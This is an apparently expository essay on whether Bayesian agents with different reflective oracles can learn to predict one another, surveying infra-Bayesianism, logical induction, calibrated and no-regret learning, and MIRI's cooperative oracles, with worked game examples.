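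As with any hypothesis built from Q̄'s forecasts, Q̄'s total log loss exceeds the copy's by at most K + C bits, where K is the length of the shortest program for the rule and C is a constant. Q̄ and the copy make the same forecasts on the odd bits, so their losses there cancel. The copy has no loss on the even bits, so Q̄'s total loss on them is at most K + C bits. If K + C is 60, Q̄ gives the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 60 times, whatever the odd bits are.

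The argument fails for Solomonoff's original predictor, because the copy needs the predictor's conditional forecasts, and a hypothesis built from those forecasts may lie outside the hypothesis class.

The same method works if a rule gives only lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is 1. Whenever Q̄'s forecast is outside the bounds, the amended copy moves it to the nearest bound. For example, if the rule is that the probability is at least 0.7 and Q̄ forecasts 0.5, the copy forecasts 0.7. This reduces the expected loss by about 0.12 bits if the true probability is 0.7, and by more if it is higher. The total expected reduction cannot exceed K + C bits, so Q̄ can't keep making the error.

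Let d_t be the distance between Q̄'s forecast in round t and the nearest permitted value, with d_t = 0 if the forecast is within the bounds. Kusum shows that for every source that obeys the bounds,

E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2 / 2

where K is now the length of the shortest program that computes both bounds. If K + C is 100, the right-hand side is about 35, and the forecast is more than 0.1 outside the bounds in at most about 3,500 rounds on average. The distance almost surely converges to zero.

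Setting the two bounds equal gives a rule that involves chance. This lets Kusum answer the question that Lattimore and colleagues left open, though only for the reflective predictor. A similar bound, about m times as large, applies to rules about the next m bits.

Kusum does not discuss games, but the theorem seems to apply to players with different oracles. Suppose Alice uses Q̄ with her own oracle, and the record of each round consists of Bob's move followed by hers. The record has some probability distribution whatever strategies they use, and the theorem holds even if that distribution is outside her class. If Bob copies Alice's previous move in every third round and otherwise follows his oracle, she learns to predict the copied moves. If he always shows heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, her forecasts approach that range. If the only computable bounds on his probability of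 showing heads are 0 and 1, the theorem does not constrain her forecasts of his moves.

The theorem also concerns prediction, not action. In Matching Pennies, forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55 both fall within Bob's range, but Alice's best moves under them are opposite. The theorem does not cover how Bob would have reacted to moves Alice never made, either.

### Acting on an incomplete model

Kosoy had earlier proposed incomplete models as an approach to the grain of truth problem itself. She thought reflective oracles "cheat" by choosing an equilibrium for every game in advance. Other agents are also only one example of environments more complex than the agent, and she expected a good theory to handle all such environments the same way. Alice can't simulate an equally powerful Bob, but she can notice facts about his behaviour.

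In the proposal, each hypothesis is a program that tosses coins and can also read bits from a second source, about which the agent assumes nothing. Shorter programs get more weight, as in Solomonoff induction. The agent then chooses the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest, a rule due to the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is the difference between the best payoff the agent could have expected against the true environment and the payoff it does expect.

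In the A/B game from earlier, the players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Suppose Alice knows only that Bob plays A with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

| Alice's rule | Her probability of playing A | Her payoff if Bob's probability is 0.3 | Her payoff if it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum regret | 8/9 | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| Best worst case | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
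| Knowing Bob's probability | 0 or 1 | 0.70 | 1.20 |

Savage's rule keeps Alice within 0.09 of the best possible payoff in either case. The worst-case rule guarantees her a slightly higher payoff, but she loses the chance of a much higher one.

Kosoy hoped to prove that if Bob's behaviour satisfies one of Alice's incomplete models, her shortfall against the best response to Bob will eventually be at most about the smallest maximum regret for that model, which is 0.09 here. She also hoped to show that such agents converge to Nash equilibria under further assumptions. Both were goals for a research programme, and the proposal proved neither. It also requires an agent to fix its whole strategy at the start, because reapplying Savage's rule after every observation could lead the agent to abandon its original plan.

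The programme developed into infra-Bayesianism. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy introduced it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in 2020 as an answer to several problems, including the grain of truth problem. Infra-Bayesianism replaced Savage's rule with the worst-case rule, under which an agent plans as if an adversary, nicknamed Murphy, chose everything that its model leaves open.

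Kosoy had at first rejected the worst-case rule because an agent that knows nothing can never guarantee more than the minimum, even after one option has paid well a thousand times. The later theory avoids this by having the agent learn which of many incomplete models are true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give each model M a value v(M), the highest expected reward per round that some action guarantees if M is true. The agent's regret over T rounds is

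T · v(M) − (expected total reward)

in the worst environment consistent with M. Suppose Alice wins by matching, and one of her models is that Bob shows heads with probability at least 0.7 in every round. Always showing heads guarantees her 0.7 a round, so v(M) is 0.7. If her regret grows more slowly than T, her average reward eventually comes close to 0.7 or exceeds it, however Bob's behaviour varies within the model. If a more generous model is also true, she has to reach its value as well.

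Appel and Kosoy characterise the classes of models for which regret can grow as T raised to a power less than one. For one large family of environments, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the average shortfall per episode to about a tenth. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. They measure regret against v(M) because the usual standard, the best action in hindsight, is too demanding. In some environments, regret by that standard must grow exponentially with episode length.

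The lower standard allows worse play. Suppose Bob shows heads in exactly 70 percent of rounds, in a fixed pattern that only a program with his oracle can compute. A Bayesian player with a grain of truth would eventually win almost every round, whereas a player can meet the infra-Bayesian guarantee by winning only 70 percent.

It also permits some foolish behaviour. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that has learned not to touch a hot stove. When the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, its day is already better than its models guarantee, so it can touch the stove and still do as well as they guarantee. Similarly, if Bob began to show heads in every round, Alice could deliberately lose three rounds in ten and still average 0.7. A model that accounts for most of the good luck would rule this out, but nobody knows which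 models an agent needs to do so. The post calls the guarantees proved so far "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory when the true environment is outside the class.

The post *infra bayesian haggling* suggests what might happen when several such agents play a repeated game. Each agent starts with the hypothesis under which it can secure the highest payoff, follows the best plan for that hypothesis until the other player's moves refute it, and then tries another. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents first defect, hoping the other will keep cooperating. When that fails, they settle for less and may end up both cooperating. They don't need to share a prior or a set of hypotheses. For a simplified setting without probabilities or irreversible mistakes, such as provoking a grim-trigger player, the post proves that a sufficiently patient agent gets at least the value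 of any true hypothesis in its class.

It only conjectures that two players usually reach an efficient outcome, meaning one that neither could improve on without harming the other. Even the conjecture assumes some agreement between the players. Both must give enough weight to hypotheses under which a certain sequence of moves leads to cooperation, and they must try matching ones at the same time. If one player has far fewer ambitious hypotheses than the other, it lowers its demands much faster, and both will most likely defect.

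### Logical induction

The betting market in Kosoy's paper generalises the one in Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016), where traders bet on mathematical statements. If Alice has Bob's program, "Bob's program outputs heads in round 1,000" is such a statement, and its price is a forecast of his move.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for computing one, but it is far too slow for practical use.

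Bob's program does not have to be among the traders' strategies. It can run much longer than any of them and can even contain its own logical inductor. If he shows heads in every third round and a trader can discover this, the prices come to reflect it, often long before anybody could finish running his program. If he shows heads in 70 percent of rounds and no trader can find any further pattern, the prices approach 0.7.

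A logical inductor can also handle a program that contradicts it. Suppose the program outputs 1 exactly when the market's price for that output is below one half. The price converges to one half. On any given day it is slightly above or below, which determines the program's output, but traders can't profit from such a small difference because their bets must vary continuously with the price. A reflective oracle resolves the same conflict by answering at random.

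Alice and Bob can run different logical inductors, so they don't need a common oracle, prior or set of forecasts. But Alice needs Bob's program or an equally exact description of him, and she must eventually find out what he did so that her traders' bets can be settled. She also loses the bound on total loss that a grain of truth provides. The main guarantees hold in the limit, and they don't establish that agents who act on these prices approach an equilibrium. Bob's coin tosses are also a problem, because no mathematical statement determines them. Kosoy's version of the market handles random observations but is not computable.

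### Calibrated and no-regret learning

Alice can demand even less of her forecasts and require only that they be calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated if the event happens in about 70 percent of the rounds in which the forecast is 70 percent, and likewise for every other forecast. Calibration doesn't require any hypothesis about where the data come from.

No deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. The less-likely-bit trick from the first section can produce a sequence in which the next bit is 1 whenever the forecast probability of 1 is at most one half, and 0 otherwise. The low forecasts are then always too low and the high ones always too high. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can avoid this by choosing its forecasts partly at random, as long as the sequence is not chosen with advance knowledge of the random choices. Kusum proves that Q̄ is calibrated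 on every sequence in a weaker sense, in which the weight of a round changes gradually with the forecast. The change is gradual because if forecasts were sorted into classes with sharp boundaries, a sequence could be constructed to take advantage of those boundaries.

In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997), Foster and Vohra consider two players who repeat a game. Each makes calibrated forecasts of the other's next action and plays whatever is best for the current round. The frequencies of their action pairs then approach the set of correlated equilibria, the arrangements introduced earlier with the traffic light example. The players' shared history can coordinate them, so they don't need a traffic light. Weak calibration is not enough to apply this theorem directly to players who use Q̄, because a player's best action can change abruptly when its forecast crosses a threshold.

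*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) describes how players can choose actions without forecasting each other's. Suppose Alice has played 100 rounds of the A/B game and chose B in 40 of them. In those 40 rounds, Bob chose A 25 times and B 15 times, so she earned 15. If she had chosen A in all 40, she would have earned 50. The difference of 35, averaged over all 100 rounds, is 0.35 per round. If she played B in the last round, she now switches to A with a probability proportional to 0.35, such as 0.07, and otherwise plays B again.

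If every player follows this procedure, then almost surely no such difference remains positive in the limit. The record of play is then close to a correlated equilibrium. This means that if somebody picked a past round at random and told each player only the action that player took in it, no player could gain on average by switching to another action.

The players need only know their own payoffs and see each other's actions, but they must play the same game repeatedly and all use a suitable learning rule. A related procedure in the same paper removes a player's regrets whatever the others do, but play approaches a correlated equilibrium only if every player's regrets disappear.

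Compared with Bayesian best response, minimizing regret mainly lacks foresight. Alice's calculation takes Bob's 40 moves as given, although he might have moved differently if she had. Suppose she plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs from the first section. Whenever her opponent cooperates, defecting would have given her 4 instead of 3, so a no-regret player ends up defecting in nearly every round and gets 1. A patient Bayesian player who learned its opponent's strategy would cooperate and get 3.

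Convergence to correlated equilibrium is also a weaker result than the one for Bayesian players with a shared oracle, whose play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the whole repeated game. Only the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria, and the players may keep moving between equilibria. Kakade and Foster get closer to Nash equilibrium in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (2004). In their process, the frequencies approach mixtures of the Nash equilibria of a single round, and the forecasts are often close to one of these equilibria. But all the players act on the same public forecast, so they again depend on a common device.

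## Can agents with different oracles learn to predict one another?

Suppose Alice and Bob play the same game repeatedly, but Alice consults one reflective oracle, O₁, and Bob consults another, O₂. If they still learned to predict each other, a better proof could remove the shared-oracle assumption, but if they didn't, much of agents' ability to predict each other would depend on sharing an oracle, as critics of the assumption suspect. No known theorem settles the question in general, but the tools described so far settle some cases.

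### Where the proof breaks

Most of the argument still holds. Alice can still use O₁ to construct her universal predictor, Q̄₁, and to play a best response to its forecasts. Bob can do the same with O₂. Each is as rational as before, given their beliefs.

The argument fails when it compares Alice's predictor, Q̄₁, with Bob's strategy. Q̄₁ dominates every strategy in O₁'s reflective class, but Bob's strategy is a program that consults O₂. Unless some program that consults O₁ behaves the same way, Q̄₁ may not dominate Bob's strategy, and without dominance the usual bound on Alice's total loss is not guaranteed. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem no longer applies, because it requires absolute continuity for every player. Leike and colleagues' result for unknown games also fails, because an environment that contains Bob may be outside O₁'s class.

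Alice may predict Bob well even without the bound. Absolute continuity concerns only what actually happens, so Bob can be easy to predict even if his oracle differs from hers. Suppose he plays A for as long as Alice does, and consults O₂ only if she plays B. If she never plays B, his moves match those of a program that always plays A, and she learns to predict them.

Learning can also fail outright. Suppose Bob always plays the move that Q̄₁ considers less likely, as in the first section, and plays B if the two moves are equally likely. We can choose O₂ so that he can do this, because Wyeth and colleagues showed that any probability distribution is computable from some reflective oracle. Alice then loses at least one bit in every round. Since Q̄₁ also dominates the hypothesis that Bob tosses a fair coin, her total loss after n rounds is at most n bits plus a constant. His moves therefore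 look like coin tosses to her, although somebody with his oracle could predict every one.

In the A/B game (2 each for matching on A, 1 each for matching on B), Alice's forecast that Bob will play A approaches one half, so she settles on A. Bob matches her about half the time, so she averages 1 per round instead of the 1.5 she could get by predicting him. Bob also averages 1, though he could get 2 per round by always playing A. The example rules out a theorem about all opponents with reflective oracles, but it is little evidence about opponents who are trying to do well.

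### What all reflective classes have in common

Alice can learn to predict some opponents whatever oracle she has, because every reflective class contains every estimable strategy. For each such strategy, the same program works with every oracle, because it computes estimates of the strategy's probabilities and uses them to pick its move without consulting an oracle. The program may run forever after some histories, and different oracles may complete it differently there, but these histories never occur because the strategy rules them out.

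Suppose Bob always plays B, and his program has a weight of 2⁻²⁰ in Alice's prior. Alice wrongly plays A only if she thinks Bob will play A with probability at least 1/3, and so B with probability at most 2/3. Each such mistake adds at least 0.58 bits to her log loss, which can't exceed 20 bits in total, so she makes at most 34 of them, whichever reflective oracle she uses. She can learn tit-for-tat, the grim triggers and any computable mixture of them in the same way.

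This common core also includes some strategies that reason about other agents. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a limited oracle that answers queries only about programs that run for a short enough time, including programs that consult the oracle itself. This limited oracle is computable, so a strategy that uses it should belong to every reflective class. An agent with any full reflective oracle could therefore learn to predict two agents that use such strategies, even if their limited oracles differ.

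Wyeth and colleagues left open whether the classes share anything beyond the estimable strategies, but computability theory suggests that they don't. If a list of reply probabilities and cutoffs does not describe a reflective oracle, a program that reads the list will eventually find a contradiction in it. Several classical theorems apply to sets whose non-members can be detected this way. A comment on *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* points out that one of them, the low basis theorem, applies to reflective oracles. Another, from Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare's work in the early 1970s, implies that there is a reflective oracle D that limits how fast the functions computed with it can grow. If a program uses D to compute a function from whole numbers to whole numbers, some ordinary program computes a function that is at least as large everywhere.

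Now suppose that a fixed sequence of moves belongs to every reflective class.

- It belongs to the class of a limit-computable oracle, so an ordinary program can make guesses that converge to it.
- It also belongs to D's class. For every m, a program with D can therefore find a stage, no earlier than m, at which the guesses for the first m moves are all correct.
- By D's limitation, an ordinary program can compute an upper bound h(m) on that stage.

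An ordinary program can now find any move in the sequence by increasing m until all the guesses for that move from stage m to stage h(m) agree. At least one of these guesses is correct, so they all are, and the sequence is therefore computable. The same method works for randomised strategies if the guesses only have to agree to within a small error. If this sketch is right, the only strategies in every reflective oracle's class are the estimable ones.

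Together, on the other hand, the classes contain everything, so for any strategy Bob might use, some reflective oracle would let Alice learn it.

### Repeated play in three cases

When both players learn, the outcome depends on whether each player's strategy belongs to the other's class. Suppose Alice and Bob repeat the A/B game and care only about the current round. Each plays A if they assign a probability above 1/3 to the other playing A, and B if they assign a lower one. For simplicity, suppose also that no forecast is ever exactly 1/3, so the history determines every move.

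If each player can use their own oracle to compute the other's strategy, both have a grain of truth. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies exactly as it does with a shared oracle, and it covers all computable repeated games and players who care about the future. The players can therefore have different oracles, as long as each player's class contains the other's strategy.

Agents with different oracles can learn to predict one another even if the oracles disagree. An oracle's cutoffs for a program that never halts can encode another oracle's reply probabilities, which another program can then look up to imitate that oracle. The fixed-point proof seems to extend to two oracles that encode each other's probabilities. We can also restrict the proof to candidate pairs in which O₁ replies yes to both programs in the one-round A/B game and O₂ replies no to both, because every permitted revision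 keeps these replies. O₁ and O₂ would then have the same reflective class but lead those programs to different equilibria. If describing how to imitate O₂ with O₁ takes 300 bits, Alice's bound for predicting Bob increases by about 300 bits.

Now suppose that Bob can compute Alice's strategy with his oracle, O₂, but she can't compute his with hers, O₁. For any O₁ there is such an O₂, because some reflective oracle records all of O₁'s reply probabilities. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't cover this case, but in the A/B game it is enough for one player to learn. Bob fails to match Alice only if he gives her move a probability of at most 2/3, which adds at least 0.58 bits to his log loss. If his prior gives her strategy a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, his total loss is at most 100 bits, so they mismatch in at most 170 rounds. After the last mismatch, Bob always plays the same move as Alice's strategy. A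 program with O₁ can compute that move, so Alice learns to predict him too.

The same idea partly extends to other games. Alice's strategy is computable from O₁, so a best response to it is as well. If Bob knew her strategy exactly, he could play well with a strategy that is also computable from O₁. But he only becomes more and more certain of her strategy, and he breaks ties with O₂. His remaining doubts and the way he breaks ties hardly matter in a game where one action is clearly better. In Matching Pennies, good play keeps the two actions almost equal in value, so they may determine every move. Players plausibly converge when best responses are clear, but nobody has proved a general theorem.

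In the hardest case, neither oracle can compute the other player's strategy, and no convergence theorem applies. For example, each oracle might encode a random sequence that the other cannot compute.

Even so, the players can't mismatch in every round from some point on. If they did, Bob would from then on play the opposite of what Alice's strategy plays. A program with O₁ can compute this hypothesis, including the finite list of Bob's earlier moves, so it is in Alice's class. Alice would therefore become nearly certain of Bob's next move and match it, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works for any pair of reflective oracles.

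It does not stop the players from mismatching infinitely often. Each might model the other's moves as random, with A coming up about a third of the time. Both forecasts would then stay near the threshold, and small changes in them would keep switching the players between A and B. If their moves were unrelated to each other, their payoffs would average about 2/3 per round, as in the game's worst equilibrium. Whether two Bayesian players with unrelated oracles can get stuck like this is an open question. If they ever settle on A, each will learn that the other has, because every reflective class contains the hypothesis that the other player will always play A from then on.

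### Learning the other player's oracle

Alice could try to learn which oracle Bob's program consults as well as which program he runs, but her hypotheses can only include oracles that she can compute using O₁. There are only countably many of those, while there are uncountably many reflective oracles, because they can encode any infinite sequence. If her hypotheses don't include O₂, observing Bob for longer won't add it.

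Alice can do better if she knows that Bob's oracle is limit-computable. Every limit-computable reflective oracle has a program that approximates it, so there are only countably many of them. Their reply probabilities fit into one infinite table, and some reflective oracle encodes the whole table. If Alice has that oracle, she can learn to predict any opponent whose reflective oracle is limit-computable, without being told which one it is. However, this doesn't put her strategy in Bob's class. The grain of truth problem returns for oracles instead of strategies, because each player's oracle now has to be among those the other considers possible.

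Bob's moves also reveal very little about O₂. Each move depends on only a few of O₂'s infinitely many answers, and many different oracles agree on those few. Even a predictor that dominated every strategy in Bob's class might not identify his oracle, for the reason Kusum gives about dominance in general. Alice doesn't need to know all of O₂ to predict Bob, but she would need far more than his moves to know that they will always be able to predict each other.

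A large set of reflective oracles would settle the question if each oracle could compute the strategies of Bayesian players who use any of the others. Two players could then choose oracles from the set separately and still have a grain of truth. The pair of oracles that record each other is such a set, but it has only two members, and someone has to build them for each other. A proof that independently chosen oracles almost never have this property would rule out the approach.

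### Building the oracles together

Wyeth and colleagues chose a single oracle with typed symbols because separate oracles would have to answer consistently about each other. That requirement suggests how two oracles could differ without ever misleading the players.

One solution is to allow every program to consult both O₁ and O₂, and to require each oracle to be right about all such programs. The fixed-point proof should still work if each candidate contains reply probabilities and cutoffs for both oracles. Alice's oracle would then describe Bob's program as it really runs, with O₂. This prevents the failure in the one-round A/B game, where Alice's oracle described what Bob would have done with her oracle. The two oracles could still differ when a threshold exactly equals a program's probability, or when a program never answers.

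The players would also have the same reflective class. A program can find O₂'s reply probability for a query by asking O₁ about a second program that sends that query to O₂ and outputs the reply.

Somebody has to construct Alice's and Bob's oracles at the same time, because an oracle that Alice had before she met Bob doesn't answer queries about programs that consult his. Alice and Bob could instead replace their oracles with a shared one that encodes both, but many such oracles exist, and they would have to agree on which to use. Agreeing on a prior, as the reflective universal inductor in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* requires, doesn't settle that choice, because one prior may fit several oracles.

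The players could avoid negotiating if each could apply the same rule alone to turn any two reflective oracles into a single joint one, and both got the same result. A version of Leike and colleagues' search might do this if it could consult both oracles and went through the queries in a standard order. But each player would need access to the other's oracle, and neither could ever be sure that the search had settled on its final answers. A useful theorem would have to show that players can follow such a rule using only what they observe in the game.

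### Choosing an oracle by a principle

Players who never communicate could still end up with the same oracle if some principle specified which one to use. When players know each other's programs, the oracle determines which equilibrium they play, so a natural idea is to choose an oracle whose equilibria are good for the players.

Researchers at MIRI developed this idea under the name "cooperative oracles". In 2017, Scott Garrabrant outlined it in *Cooperative Oracles Introduction*, the first of a planned series of posts on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Each program has a utility function, which might be written in a comment in its source code. A cooperative oracle is roughly a reflective oracle that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other reflective oracle would make some program better off without making another worse off.

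The post's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player cooperates with the same probability as the other. Any common probability c is consistent, so there are infinitely many solutions. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), each player's expected payoff is 1 + 2c. Both do best when c is 1, and a cooperative oracle selects that solution. But the oracle can't change the rules the programs follow. Players who choose the best response to each other still defect, because mutual defection is their only consistent solution.

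Ordinary Pareto optimality does not work here because every reflective oracle satisfies it. For every program with some utility function, there is another with exactly the opposite one, so any change that helps the first harms the second. The proposal therefore judges what happens in a game by counting only the programs that the players depend on. One program depends on another if it queries the oracle about that program, directly or through other programs. Somebody who wants both prisoners to defect has no influence if neither prisoner refers to that person's program.

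This works for the A/B game between known programs. The three consistent solutions give each player payoffs of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively, so both players prefer the first, and every cooperative oracle should lead them to play A. Alice and Bob could therefore have different cooperative oracles and still coordinate in the first round, having agreed only on the principle. A related post, *Distributed Cooperation*, describes a procedure that finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, the kind of outcome a cooperative oracle produces, for a game with any number of players and moves. Players could agree on a procedure much more easily than on an infinite list of replies.

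The principle helps less when the players' interests conflict. In the game with ten dollars, every equilibrium that divides the whole sum is Pareto optimal, so two cooperative oracles may still differ on who gets nine dollars. Garrabrant leaves each player to specify what it considers fair, and says that how to define this is still wide open.

Deciding who counts as a spectator is also a problem. The definition, which the post calls clunky, is based on a program's text. Suppose one of the prisoners' programs includes a query about the person who wants them to defect, but ignores the reply. The program behaves as before, but under this definition it now depends on that person, so that person's losses now count. More cooperation is then no longer an improvement for everyone, so the principle may not select it. The post suggests defining dependence by what programs compute instead of how they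 are written, but calls this a hard problem.

Bayesian players don't know each other's programs, so they need the same hypothesis class, or at least classes that contain each other's strategies. Pareto optimality does little to determine how an oracle completes a program that never answers, because for anyone who would benefit from one completion, there could be someone else who would benefit from another. These completions can encode any sequence, so two cooperative oracles may agree about every simple coordination game and still have different reflective classes.

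A principle could solve this problem without singling out one oracle, as long as any two oracles that satisfied it could compute each other. Players who chose separately would then have the same class, and the convergence theorem for repeated games would apply. Neither Pareto optimality nor any other principle proposed so far is known to guarantee this.
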